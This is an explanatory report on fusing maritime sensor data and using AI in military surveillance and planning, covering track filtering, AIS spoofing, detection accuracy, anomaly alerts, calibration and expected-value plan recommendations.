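The term $Q$ allows for whatever the simple model leaves out, such as a change of speed. The variance grows with each prediction because there has been no new observation of the ship. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) applies a fuller version to ships worldwide. Its filter stores each ship's latitude and longitude and the rates at which they are changing. It assumes constant speed and heading between reports, which is reasonable over a few minutes because ships are heavy and rarely accelerate abruptly.

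Now a report arrives with position $z$ and variance $R$. The matching test compares the squared gap between report and prediction with the variance that such a gap should have if both concern the same ship:

$$d^2 = \frac{(z - x^-)^2}{P^- + R}.$$

Engineers call $d$ the Mahalanobis distance, and they call the largest value they accept the gate. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, 95% of correct pairs have a $d^2$ below 3.84. A one-kilometre gap can therefore exceed the gate for two precise sensors but fall well within it for two imprecise ones.

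If the report passes, the filter updates the track:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad x = x^- + K(z - x^-), \qquad P = (1-K)\,P^-.$$

The gain $K$ is how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the new report, as a fraction of the gap between them. The less reliable the prediction is compared with the report, the larger $K$ is.

Suppose the coastal radar puts the ship 10.0 km from the harbour entrance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 km. A satellite report for the same moment puts it at 10.6 km, with a standard deviation of 0.4 km. The variances are 0.04 and 0.16, so $d^2 = 0.36/0.20 = 1.8$, and the reports pass the test. The gain is $0.04/0.20 = 0.2$, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the satellite's figure, to 10.12 km, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.18 km. Weighting each report by the inverse of its variance gives the same result, with weights of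 25 for the radar and 6.25 for the satellite.

The Indian Army's 2022 request includes a rule to keep the newest report. If the satellite report came last, this rule would replace a position accurate to 0.2 km with one accurate to 0.4 km.

A pass means only that the two reports could concern the same ship. A fishing boat at 10.6 km would have passed too. When several reports and tracks are close together, the software calculates the distance for every possible pair and looks for the best overall assignment of reports to tracks. *NavEYE* (2026) describes this procedure for matching AIS reports to radar contacts. A report that fits no track starts a new track, which usually remains tentative until further reports confirm it.

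Identifying a ship requires separate evidence. AIS messages carry an MMSI, a number that identifies the ship's radio, and often an IMO number, which stays with a ship throughout its working life. Neither proves which ship is transmitting, and a photograph of a freighter with its name painted over may show only its type. The software can also swap the tracks of two ships that pass close together. The display then shows two correct positions with the wrong names, and later position reports will not expose the mistake because they still fit the tracks.

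### One report counted twice

The filter's arithmetic assumes that the two reports have independent errors. This assumption fails if the radar report reaches headquarters twice, once directly and once inside a summary from another command, and the software counts it as two observations. The estimate then stays at 10.0 km, but its standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.14 km even though no sensor has observed the ship again.

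| What the software combines | Estimate (km) | Stated deviation (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| Radar and satellite, independent | 10.12 | 0.18 |
| Radar counted twice | 10.00 | 0.14 |
| Radar counted twice, and satellite | 10.07 | 0.13 |

The position in the last row is nearly as good as it would be without the duplicate, since its true deviation is still about 0.18 km. Only the stated confidence is badly wrong, which makes the error hard to notice. Suppose the ship has not moved and a second satellite report, as precise as the first, puts it at 10.9 km. The report would pass against the correct track, where $d^2$ is about 3.2. Against the overconfident track $d^2$ is about 3.9, so the software rejects the report and starts a second track, which shows staff two ships instead of one.

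A single duplicate matters only in marginal cases like this one, but duplicates can accumulate. If two headquarters hold the same radar track, send it to each other, and each treat the other's copy as independent, every exchange halves the variance they calculate for the position. After six exchanges, both would report the position as accurate to within 25 metres, although their only evidence is one radar report accurate to 200 metres.

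The best way to avoid counting the same observation twice is to record each report's provenance. If every report has a permanent identifier, a sensor name and an observation time, the software can discard copies and recognise when two summaries rest on the same observation. This works only if those details stay with the report as it is passed on, and they are lost if an officer retypes the position into a slide.

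Reports from different sensors can also share a cause of error. A ship's AIS position and the position its captain gives by radio may both come from one GPS receiver. If an aircraft's record of its own position is wrong, the location assigned to its photograph will be wrong too. Provenance should therefore include what each sensor depended on, which a simple list of sources will miss.

Where nobody knows how far two estimates overlap, covariance intersection offers a safer way to combine them. It divides one unit of weight between them, $\omega$ for the first and $1-\omega$ for the second:

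$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_A} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_B}, \qquad \frac{x}{P} = \frac{\omega\,x_A}{P_A} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,x_B}{P_B}.$$

For two copies of the radar report, the deviation stays at 0.2 km whatever the value of $\omega$. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same case with two estimates of variance 1. Ordinary fusion lowers the calculated variance to 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

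However, covariance intersection also gives up real gains in accuracy. With equal weights, the radar and satellite reports again combine to 10.12 km, but with a deviation of 0.25 km, which is worse than the radar alone. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all its inputs as fully correlated, so it cannot use any independent information they contain. It does better in two dimensions if, for example, one sensor is accurate in range and the other in bearing. But it cannot correct an input whose stated deviation is too small.

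Most headquarters fall between the two extremes, since staff know that some reports share a source but not how much of the error they share. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, consider fusion mature for cases where nothing is known about the correlation, but describe cases of partial knowledge as active research. A headquarters that keeps good records of where its reports come from can do better with ordinary fusion, so covariance intersection makes more sense as a fallback than as a substitute for those records.

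### What Indian networks cannot yet join

The Indian Coast Guard described its difficulties in the Defence Innovation Organisation's *Defence India Startup Challenge 14*, a 2026 list of 82 problems that the Indian services want start-ups to solve. Its coastal network will have 104 radar stations once the last sites join. The stations send their data to control rooms at state, regional and national level, where software from the manufacturer BEL already fuses the positions, but most of the gaps involve other kinds of data.

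Ships bound for Indian ports send advance security notices, which reach the Coast Guard by e-mail as PDF, Word or spreadsheet files. The Coast Guard says the notices contain vital information that it cannot store in a structured database or join to AIS tracks. The radar stations record radio conversations with ships, but only as audio, so nobody can search them for a ship's name. The software also cannot check whether the identity a ship broadcasts is authentic. Watchkeepers make these connections themselves, and the Coast Guard acknowledges that tired operators are likely to miss subtle patterns in busy periods.

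The replacement should handle about 350,000 tracks and take in satellite images, fishing-boat transponder data, ship registers and sanctions lists. It should compare AIS with radar to find ships that have switched AIS off or are broadcasting a false position. The Coast Guard also wants it to tell apart two distant vessels that transmit the same MMSI.

Matching is harder at large scale. If each of 350,000 tracks received one correct report, a gate that accepts 95% of correct pairs would reject about 17,500 of those reports. Designers can widen the gate, but the system then matches more reports to the wrong ship.

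The Coast Guard also asks for an "unambiguous" common picture. The display has to be easy for a watchkeeper to read, but if two reports could belong to either of two ships, it also has to show that uncertainty. Software that always picks one answer would meet the request as worded but mislead its users.

The Navy's warships contain many embedded systems, which are computers built into equipment such as sensors and machinery. Sailors can often see the data on the equipment's own screens, but according to the Defence Innovation Organisation, the Navy has no standard way to extract it automatically in a form that other programs can read. Tapping into the equipment could also disrupt it, which is unacceptable when a ship may need that equipment in combat. The Navy therefore wants hardware that copies the data without interfering with the equipment, translates it and passes it on in a structured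 form. It has asked for four units to begin with.

The Navy is still far from achieving its ambitions. Its 2026 maritime strategy, which Mishra quotes, says its networks are evolving to support "real-time targeting grade fusion of multi-source data". That phrase implies positions precise enough to aim a weapon at, from sources that agree on time, place and identity. The Navy cannot yet routinely copy data out of its own ships' equipment, which is a much simpler task that it needs to finish first.

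### Ships that broadcast false positions

AIS data can be false in two ways. In GPS spoofing, a transmitter sends counterfeit satellite signals that overpower the real ones. Nearby ships calculate a wrong position, and their AIS sets broadcast it, although nobody on board intends to deceive. Alternatively, someone on board or elsewhere can falsify the AIS message itself.

Raymaker and colleagues measured the first kind worldwide, using satellite and shore recordings of AIS from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for reported positions more than 5 km from the filter's prediction, speeds above 60 knots, and ships on dry land. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's positions over half an hour were implausible, and found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels. They then looked for places where many unrelated ships had reported implausible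 positions at the same time, which a faulty receiver on one ship cannot explain.

They found 31 such zones and judged the evidence of spoofing to be strong in 22. Outside reports or known conflicts support 13 of these. The other nine rest on the pattern alone, so 13 is the safer figure for military use. One of the 13 is in the Red Sea. False tracks there lay on the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as those the container ship *MSC Antonia* broadcast before it ran aground five months later. The method misses displacements of less than 5 km, so the total is probably an undercount. A distance of 5 km is 25 times the radar error in the worked example, and a patrol boat sent to a position even 4 km off might well find nothing.

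Spoofing can put both obviously false and convincing ship movements on a headquarters display. Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* describes about 120 ships that appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, at nearly 50 knots, which any watchkeeper would dismiss. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reports that on 10 March 2026 interference made ships off the Emirates appear to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. An officer counting ships entering the strait could easily have believed this. Analysts at the tracking company MarineTraffic recognised the movements as false because they did not match the headings the ships were reporting.

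False AIS messages can make a nonexistent ship appear on tracking services. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes a supertanker called *Khat Shekan* that appeared on some services on 22 November 2026, leaving the Persian Gulf. By the next day its signals placed it beyond the American blockade. It had no IMO number and no earlier voyages, and analysts think it may not exist. The matching test does not detect such a ship if its false positions form a smooth track, because each one fits the prediction. Checking the ship's identity against a register or looking for it with another sensor works better.

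Checking a report against another sensor is practical only where another sensor covers the area. Raymaker and colleagues point out that sanctioned tankers falsify their positions to deceive distant observers who rely on AIS from satellites, and do not expect to fool a port that can see them. Comparing AIS with coastal radar, as the Coast Guard proposes, should therefore work well near the coast but do little for a headquarters watching the open ocean.

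India's Navy wants to be able to deceive in the same way. It has challenged start-ups to build a secure AIS that would let its ships and boats share their true positions on an encrypted channel and broadcast false ones on the ordinary channel when necessary. Hiding a warship is a legitimate reason to broadcast false positions, but they will enter India's own picture of the sea unless the Coast Guard's software also receives the encrypted ones.

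### Silence, old data and broken links

When a ship switches AIS off, its symbol may disappear from the display or remain at the last reported position. Switching it off is weak evidence of intent by itself, since captains near Hormuz have been turning their transponders off to avoid attack. JMIC warned that Iranian attacks and harassment continued, particularly against ships with AIS on. Jamming, which drowns out satellite navigation signals without replacing them, can also leave a ship without a position to report. An expert witness told a British parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day suffered jamming in the strait in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). No one at the hearing seems to have explained how he counted them.

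When a track receives no new reports, the software can only predict the ship's position. If the ship's speed is uncertain by one knot, the position is uncertain by almost 2 km after an hour and 11 km after six. The gate widens to match, as *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) explains for racing cars. After an hour without reports, the freighter's track would accept a radar contact up to 3.7 km from the predicted position, even if the contact was a fishing boat. The display would then show the fishing boat under the freighter's name, with a recent update time.

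The software has to delete a track when it has gone too long without a new observation. The roadside system in *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) deletes a vehicle after about five seconds without a radar match. Ships need much longer, and no single time limit suits all of them. Deleting tracks too early removes real ships from the map, while waiting too long fills it with ships that left hours ago. Showing the age of the last observation and a growing circle of uncertainty would help with both problems, provided staff don't turn the circles off to reduce clutter on the screen.

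A broken link to a radar station can make an area look calm, because existing tracks continue along their predicted courses and no new ones appear. Empty sea looks the same as sea that nobody is watching, unless the display also marks which areas the sensors currently cover. Communication links and position data may also fail together, since both often depend on satellites. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the British hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. The National reports that he expected soldiers to be able to fight without them, using maps and compasses, but not efficiently.

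Secrecy can produce gaps even when every link works, because armed forces keep reports of different classification levels on separate networks. If the aircraft's photograph of the freighter is secret because it reveals how good the camera is, the Navy's display shows a freighter with a painted-over name, while the Coast Guard's shows an unidentified contact. Each picture looks complete to the people using it. An officer can release a version without the sensitive details, but this takes time and often removes the source. The receiving headquarters then can't recognise the report as a copy of one it already holds. A coded identifier that reveals nothing about the sensor would solve much of this, if both networks used the same codes.

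The Navy's requirements for its own AI model cover both problems. According to the Defence Innovation Organisation, the model must respect classification levels and keep working in "denied, degraded and disconnected conditions". A ship's computer can run a model without a connection. Reconnecting is harder, because the ship and the headquarters then each hold a track that began with the same observations and later diverged. The software has to sort the delayed reports by observation time and avoid counting the shared observations twice.

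## Finding objects and unusual behaviour in the data

Most tracks on a headquarters display don't interest the staff there, and two kinds of software help them pick out the few that do. Image recognition finds and names objects in photographs, video and radar images. Anomaly detection flags movements that depart from a normal pattern. Both score each object or track, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before an officer sees an alert.

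### From labelled images to a detection

People first draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label each box "tank", "lorry" or "freighter". The model, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, then produces its own boxes and labels for the same images. A training program measures how far these are from the human answers, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The trained model takes a new photograph and returns boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.83 for "freighter" can be read as an 83% chance that the object is a freighter only if somebody has checked such scores against what the objects turned out to be.

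Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The Pentagon started that programme in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video, and the Maven Smart System grew out of it. Pierson (2026) adds in *Sensing the Threat* that negative examples, such as pictures of farm machinery that looks like artillery, often matter as much as pictures of the target. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets imagery for the U.S. military and intelligence services.

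Labels also need the right level of detail for their users. Pierson notes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, whereas someone choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 from a newer T-90. Early Maven models produced much less detailed labels. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson says the aim was to distinguish men, women and children, who sometimes differed by only three pixels, but Microsoft once gave up and used just "people" and "vehicles". She says this early case does not represent today's algorithms.

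Two measures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{all detections}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{all real objects}}.$$

Suppose a set of photographs contains 50 freighters. With the threshold at 0.5, the model marks 60 objects as freighters, 45 of them correctly, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. With the threshold at 0.8, it marks 32 objects, 30 of them correctly. Precision rises to 94%, but recall falls to 60%. Raising the threshold cannot increase recall, because it only removes detections.

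Researchers often summarise this trade-off with one number, average precision, which is the mean precision over all levels of recall. Its mean across object classes is called mean average precision (mAP), and a perfect score is 100. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the human-drawn box closely enough. An mAP of 57 therefore does not mean that the detector found 57% of the vehicles.

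### Learning what normal shipping looks like

The simplest way to find unusual ships is to write down what counts as unusual. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of anomaly in AIS data: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, arriving late in port, coming very close to another vessel, and entering a forbidden zone. A programmer can turn each into a rule, such as "raise an alert if a cargo ship spends more than an hour within 500 metres of a submarine cable". The watchkeeper then knows why an alert appeared. But rules detect only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and a crew that learns of the one-hour limit can leave after 50 minutes.

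Statistical route models derive the pattern from past voyages. The software groups similar tracks, calculates each group's typical path and how widely ships spread around it, and scores new tracks by their distance from that path. If freighters on one route have passed a headland at an average distance of 12 km, with a standard deviation of 1.5 km, a freighter passing at 18 km is four standard deviations from the average. *STCAD* (2026) applies this kind of grouping to terabytes of AIS data. An officer can still see the reason for an alert by looking at the usual lane on a map. These models perform poorly where traffic doesn't follow lanes, such as on fishing grounds.

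Neural sequence models treat a voyage somewhat as a language model treats a sentence. From the reports so far, the model estimates how probable each possible next position, speed and course is. If $x_t$ is the report at time $t$, a typical anomaly score for a voyage of $n$ reports is

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The score is high when the ship keeps doing things to which the model gave a low probability. An autoencoder, another kind of neural network, compresses a track and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the track is unusual. Such models can detect combinations of speed, turning and location that nobody would write a rule for, but the watchkeeper can't tell from the score alone why a track was flagged.

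Context helps with all these methods, since zigzagging is normal for a trawler but odd for a tanker. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) found that even a standard autoencoder raises more relevant alerts with separate thresholds for each vessel type and navigational status. The crew enters the status, such as "at anchor" or "engaged in fishing", in the AIS set, so a dishonest crew can choose the one with the most lenient threshold.

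*Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) describes a hybrid method for detecting anomalous voyages in the Baltic Sea. The method scatters points over the water and joins neighbouring points wherever the straight line between them crosses no land. The shortest path through this network gives a baseline for each voyage. The method then calculates how much longer the ship's track was than the baseline, how far the ship strayed from it, how much its speed and heading varied, and how long it stayed near submarine cables. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, uses these measurements to classify the voyage as normal or anomalous.

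The researchers had 858 real voyages by general cargo ships from 2017 to 2019, which they treated as normal, but too few known anomalies to train a model. They therefore made 858 artificial anomalies by distorting real voyages, for example by adding weaving or random turns, or roughly doubling a ship's speed near a cable. On voyages kept back for testing, the model caught 122 of 171 anomalies and wrongly flagged 38 of 172 normal voyages, for a precision of 76% and a recall of 71%.

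The weakness of this test is that its anomalies are artificial. Oliva and colleagues acknowledge that the speed distortion corresponds to one of the quantities the model measures, and that they still need real anomalies to confirm the result. A ship dragging its anchor across a cable would also be more likely to slow down than to double its speed. The problem is common in this field. *AIS-LLM* (2025), which applies a language model to the task, also relied on anomalies inserted into normal tracks. Because the tests use different waters and invented anomalies, readers can't use their scores to tell which method is best.

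### Twenty ships among twenty thousand

Half the voyages in the Baltic data set were anomalous, but in real traffic the share is tiny. Suppose a headquarters watches 20,000 vessel tracks, of which 20 matter, and its detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The staff would receive about 218 alerts, of which 18 would be real and about 200 false, so only about 8% would be real.

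The table compares this setting with a stricter threshold, a looser one, and a program that never raises an alert. The figures for the stricter and looser thresholds are assumptions, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Ships found (of 20) | False alerts | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 19 | 999 | 2% | 95.0% |
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | 200 | 8% | 99.0% |
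| Stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 14 | 20 | 41% | 99.9% |
| Never raises an alert | 0 | 0 | undefined | 99.9% |

Accuracy, the share of all tracks that the software classifies correctly, is useless here because the program that never raises an alert classifies 19,980 of the 20,000 tracks correctly. That is more than the original detector and slightly more than the stricter one. The Indian Army's 90% figure from Operation Sindoor has the same weakness.

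The stricter threshold produces 184 fewer alerts than the original but misses four more ships. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the staff save about 31 hours, or nearly eight hours for each additional ship missed. That saving is worthwhile if the four ships are fishing without a licence, but not if any of them is laying mines. To set the threshold sensibly, a vendor needs to know what the headquarters is looking for and how many people are available to check alerts.

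The Baltic model does much worse at this rate. If it caught 71% of the 20 ships and wrongly flagged 22% of the others, as in the test, it would raise about 4,400 alerts, of which 14 would be real. Its precision would fall from 76% to 0.3% with no change to the model. Precision measured in a test can therefore greatly overstate precision in use. These figures don't forecast how the model would perform, because a real user would choose a stricter threshold.

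These systems process so much data that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. On the Indian Coast Guard's 350,000 tracks, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 3,500 false alerts. MeriTalk (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, spoke of using AI to sift through millions of detections a day. If one in a hundred were wrong, analysts would face 10,000 errors for every million detections.

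### When conditions change

Models also perform worse on data unlike their training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the success rate of Maven models was 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, presumably because the training images showed intact tanks.

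Camouflage is a domain shift that the enemy creates on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types, with and without camouflage. They also tried to make the detector more robust by using an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP).

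| Test photographs | Trained on plain vehicles | With edited pictures added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The edited pictures recovered a little less than half the loss without lowering the score on plain vehicles, but they did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering that the editing model could not draw convincingly. Stein and colleagues then tuned the editor on 14 pairs of images and made half the training set artificial, which raised the multi-spectral score to 79.8 but cut the score for all camouflage to 64.9. The method therefore works best on camouflage the developers already know about. The test was also fairly easy. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, where the hard part was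 telling similar vehicles apart, whereas in drone or satellite images the vehicle may be difficult to see at all.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, some of it snowy. The models only had to find "people" and "vehicles", but the best average precision was 29.3%, even under the more lenient rule for how closely a model's box must overlap the human-drawn one. Under a stricter rule, no model reached 10% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air. Some of the poor scores reflect a technicality, because the human-drawn box included a tank's gun barrel and the model's box did not.

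The study can't isolate the effect of snow, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway. It does show that adapting a model to one view can make it worse at another. After further training on drone images of Chinese cities, one model's score on aerial footage rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, while its score on ground footage fell from 26.9% to 18.9%.

These results come from models that had never seen military footage, so they are little evidence of what Maven can do now. They do suggest that a force cannot assume a good civilian detector will work on a battlefield. In the neighbouring field of landmine detection, *SULAND v2* (2026) lists soil, vegetation, shadows, season and camera angle among the conditions that vary, and notes that very few studies have measured their effect.

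New equipment causes the same problem more slowly. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed data set quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify vehicles and use deception, and that approval processes freeze a model when it most needs updating. To speed up approval, NGA invited companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). That is quick for a government, but still much slower than an army can change how its tanks look, since hanging new netting takes an afternoon.

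War changes shipping too. With many ships avoiding the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and others sailing with AIS off, a model trained on the strait's peacetime traffic would flag much of the remaining traffic, and its users would soon stop reading the alerts. Retraining on wartime traffic would reduce the alerts, but the model would then treat ships with AIS off as normal, which would help smugglers go unnoticed. Oliva and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same two years of Baltic traffic, so their results don't show how it would perform after such a change.

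### What is known about military accuracy

The public figures for Maven are old and hard to compare. Its first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In the best-known comparison with people, which dates from 2024 or earlier, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. The 60% figure does not necessarily mean that Maven got worse, because the tasks and images differed from those in the 2017 trials.

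Models have improved since then, and Manson told Democracy Now! that supporting Ukraine from 2022 was one of the main opportunities to improve them. In one case American analysts reported a suspected mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that its Maven work has improved models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The claim is plausible for clear images of familiar equipment. But the agency is judging its own product, and no later test against human analysts seems to be public.

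India has published even less about satellite-imagery software by Cyran AI, a start-up from the technology institute IIT Delhi. The Army exhibited the software on Vijay Diwas, the December anniversary of India's victory in the 1971 war. According to RNA Media's *Indian Army Showcases AI-Based Technologies at Army House on Vijay Diwas*, the software, which grew out of an iDEX project, identifies objects, detects changes across 40 classes, sends alerts about events as they happen and processes video from drones.

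The software accepts ordinary photographs as well as radar, infrared and hyperspectral images. This variety could help with some of the shifts described above, because radar works through cloud and at night, and hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of colour, can sometimes distinguish painted netting from leaves. However, the software needs labelled examples from each kind of sensor, and it needs far more of them for 40 classes than for two. RNA Media gives no accuracy figure, so an outsider cannot tell whether the software finds nearly everything in all 40 classes or does well only on a few easy ones.

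### Unusual does not mean hostile

A correct detection can still lead to a terrible decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people watching the surveillance feeds had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

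The software was right by the measures in this section, because there was a vehicle. But a "vehicle" label doesn't show who is inside. A commander under pressure made that judgement, and the car may well have looked hostile because it had appeared so close to the raid.

The same difficulty arises with ships, though it is less urgent. The software measures rarity, which overlaps only a little with hostility. Each of the five kinds of AIS anomaly has ordinary causes. For example, a storm may delay an arrival, an engine fault may leave a ship drifting near a cable, or two vessels may meet at sea to transfer a pilot. A competent smuggler, meanwhile, may keep to the shipping lane at a normal speed with AIS on, and no anomaly score will identify him.

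The Indian Coast Guard's requirement, published by iDEX, includes an AI assistant to help watchkeepers find "factors of suspicion" when they investigate a vessel. This would be useful, but a list of only suspicious factors would make almost any ship look guilty, so the assistant should also have to list the innocent explanations and the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the weather at the time or a call to the ship's agent.

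### Feedback, calibration and ranking

Developers often want to improve a model by retraining it on analysts' verdicts, but this works only if the verdicts are independent of the model. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. If developers used such clicks as labels, the 218 alerts in the example would become 218 "confirmed" ships, including 200 innocent ones. The retrained model would give similar ships higher scores, and its measured agreement with the analysts would be perfect.

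Nobody investigates a track that raised no alert, so the two ships that the detector missed enter the training data wrongly labelled as normal. To find such ships, it makes more sense to check tracks just below the alert threshold and use evidence from elsewhere, such as later arrests, than to check a random sample of unflagged tracks. With only two such ships among nearly 20,000, a random sample of 200 would have about a 2% chance of containing either. Analysts also need a "don't know" button, because without one they have to record an unresolved alert as a yes or a no.

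Calibration makes scores easier to act on. A model is calibrated if, among all the alerts it scores at 80%, about 80% turn out to be real. A model trained on equal numbers of normal and anomalous ships will usually be far too confident in real traffic. If its scores were calibrated on the balanced data, a simple correction follows from probability theory:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

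where $p$ is the original score, $\pi$ is the share of ships in real traffic that matter, and $p'$ is the corrected probability. With 20 such ships in 20,000, $\pi$ is 0.001. A score of 0.90 then becomes a probability of about 0.9%, and even 0.99 becomes only 9%. An officer would treat "99%" and "9%" very differently, though they describe the same ship.

The correction needs an estimate of $\pi$, which nobody knows exactly, and it assumes that ships of each kind look as they did in training. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, so staff have to recheck calibration whenever conditions change. They also need guidance on using confidence scores. Pierson, who favours much wider use of computer vision and wants machines to do the first search by default, concedes that American doctrine provides little.

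Ranking is easier for the model, because the scores only have to be in the right order. On the table's figures, a watch team with time for 34 checks could start with the highest score and find 14 of the 20 ships. The next 184 alerts contain four more, so a team with spare hours can decide whether to continue. The drawback of a fixed daily number is that the software still fills the list on a quiet day, while on a bad day the 35th ship has to wait until the next day.

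Software that ranks ships for checking should account for both the probability that a ship is a threat and the harm it could do. A ship with a 5% chance of laying mines should be checked before one with a 50% chance of fishing illegally, but ranking by probability alone would reverse that order. A commander should decide how much weight to give each type of harm, preferably before the list appears.

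## Forecasts, recommended plans and language models

A list that ranks ships by probability and harm is already advice about where to look first. Software that recommends a plan does a larger version of the same calculation. It needs a forecast of how the enemy may respond to each plan, a value for each outcome, and a way to exclude plans that the force cannot carry out or is not permitted to.

### Two plans and two enemy responses

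Suppose the staff now suspect that the freighter is carrying smuggled weapons. The northern patrol vessel can reach it in time to seize the whole cargo. The southern vessel would arrive later, after the freighter's crew had thrown some of the weapons overboard. But the freighter could be a decoy, with a second boat waiting to slip through the northern waters. The staff put the chance of a second boat at 40% and give each outcome a value from 0 to 100.

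| Plan | No second boat (60%) | Second boat (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the northern vessel | 90 | 20 | 62 |
| Send the southern vessel | 60 | 50 | 56 |

The expected value of a plan is the average value of its outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. For the northern vessel, this is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62. In general, the software looks for the plan

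$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_r p(r \mid a)\,v(a, r),$$

where $A$ is the set of permitted plans, $p(r \mid a)$ is the probability of enemy response $r$ if the force carries out plan $a$, and $v(a, r)$ is the value of the result. The constraints determine which plans belong to $A$. A plan that needs more fuel than the vessel carries, or that breaks the rules on using force, is out however well it would score.

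On these figures the software recommends the northern vessel. But if the chance of a second boat is 60%, the northern plan scores 48 and the southern plan 54. The ranking changes at 50%, and intelligence about smugglers is rarely good enough to distinguish a 40% chance from a 60% chance.

Changing one value can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the probability stays at 40%, but the commander regards letting the second boat through as a complete failure, worth 0 instead of 20. The northern plan then scores 54 and the southern plan still scores 56, so the recommendation changes to the southern plan without any new information about the smugglers.

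The table also assumes that the smugglers behave the same way whichever vessel leaves. If they are watching the northern vessel, its departure makes a second boat more likely. If the chance of a second boat is 60% under the northern plan and 40% under the southern one, the scores are 48 and 56. Records of past smuggling can't supply the 60% figure if the northern vessel has never left its area before.

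An average also doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. In the original table the northern plan has the higher average, but its worst outcome is worth 20, compared with 50 for the southern plan. A commander who mainly wants to avoid the worst case would send the southern vessel without needing any probabilities. A break-even point is usually more useful to an officer than a pair of scores, because someone with local knowledge can dispute "send the northern vessel unless a second boat is more likely than not" more easily than "62 against 56".

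### Where the values come from

Someone has to choose the numbers that represent the commander's priorities in the calculation. In *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a U.S. Army Research Laboratory experiment with machine-generated courses of action, a plan for a simulated attack across a river earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and for each retreat back over a bridge.

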